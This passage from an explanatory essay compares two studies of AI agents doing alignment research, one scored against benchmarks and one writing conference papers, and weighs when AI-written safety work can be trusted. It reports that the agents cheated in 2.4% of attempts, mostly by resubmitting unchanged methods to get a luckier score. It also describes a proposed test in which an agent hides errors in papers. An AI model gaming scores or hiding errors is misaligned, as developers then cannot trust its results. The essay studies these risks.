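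The best-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the behaviour. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method scored higher than theirs on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

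Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the results. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a metric to improve. People had already decided which behaviours mattered and how to measure them, so an agent could try a method, see whether the number went up, and try another. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. They could learn from a reviewer's "weak reject" that something was wrong, but not which of many possible changes would help.

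The standards also differed, since improving a small model is easier than writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. A cleaner comparison would give the same agents the same question with and without a score.

Chen and colleagues' results support Leike and Carlsmith's optimism about the measurable part of alignment research, though Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that agents are worse at judgement than at engineering. But neither study tests Bowkis and colleagues' main fear, which is research that looks convincing but is wrong. The rejected papers didn't convince anybody. To test this fear, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

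For now, a developer can rely heavily on a verdict when agents are searching for training methods. A failed attempt uses half an hour of computing, the developer can delete the model, and a hidden benchmark will expose many false successes. Releasing a much more capable system based on an AI-written safety assessment is riskier, because the developer may be unable to undo the harm and the pieces of evidence may all depend on the same false assumption. In the example of the ten studies, the system has about a 91% chance of being safe. Under the rule for accepting work, that justifies a release only if the harm from an unsafe system would be less than about ten times the benefit of a safe one.
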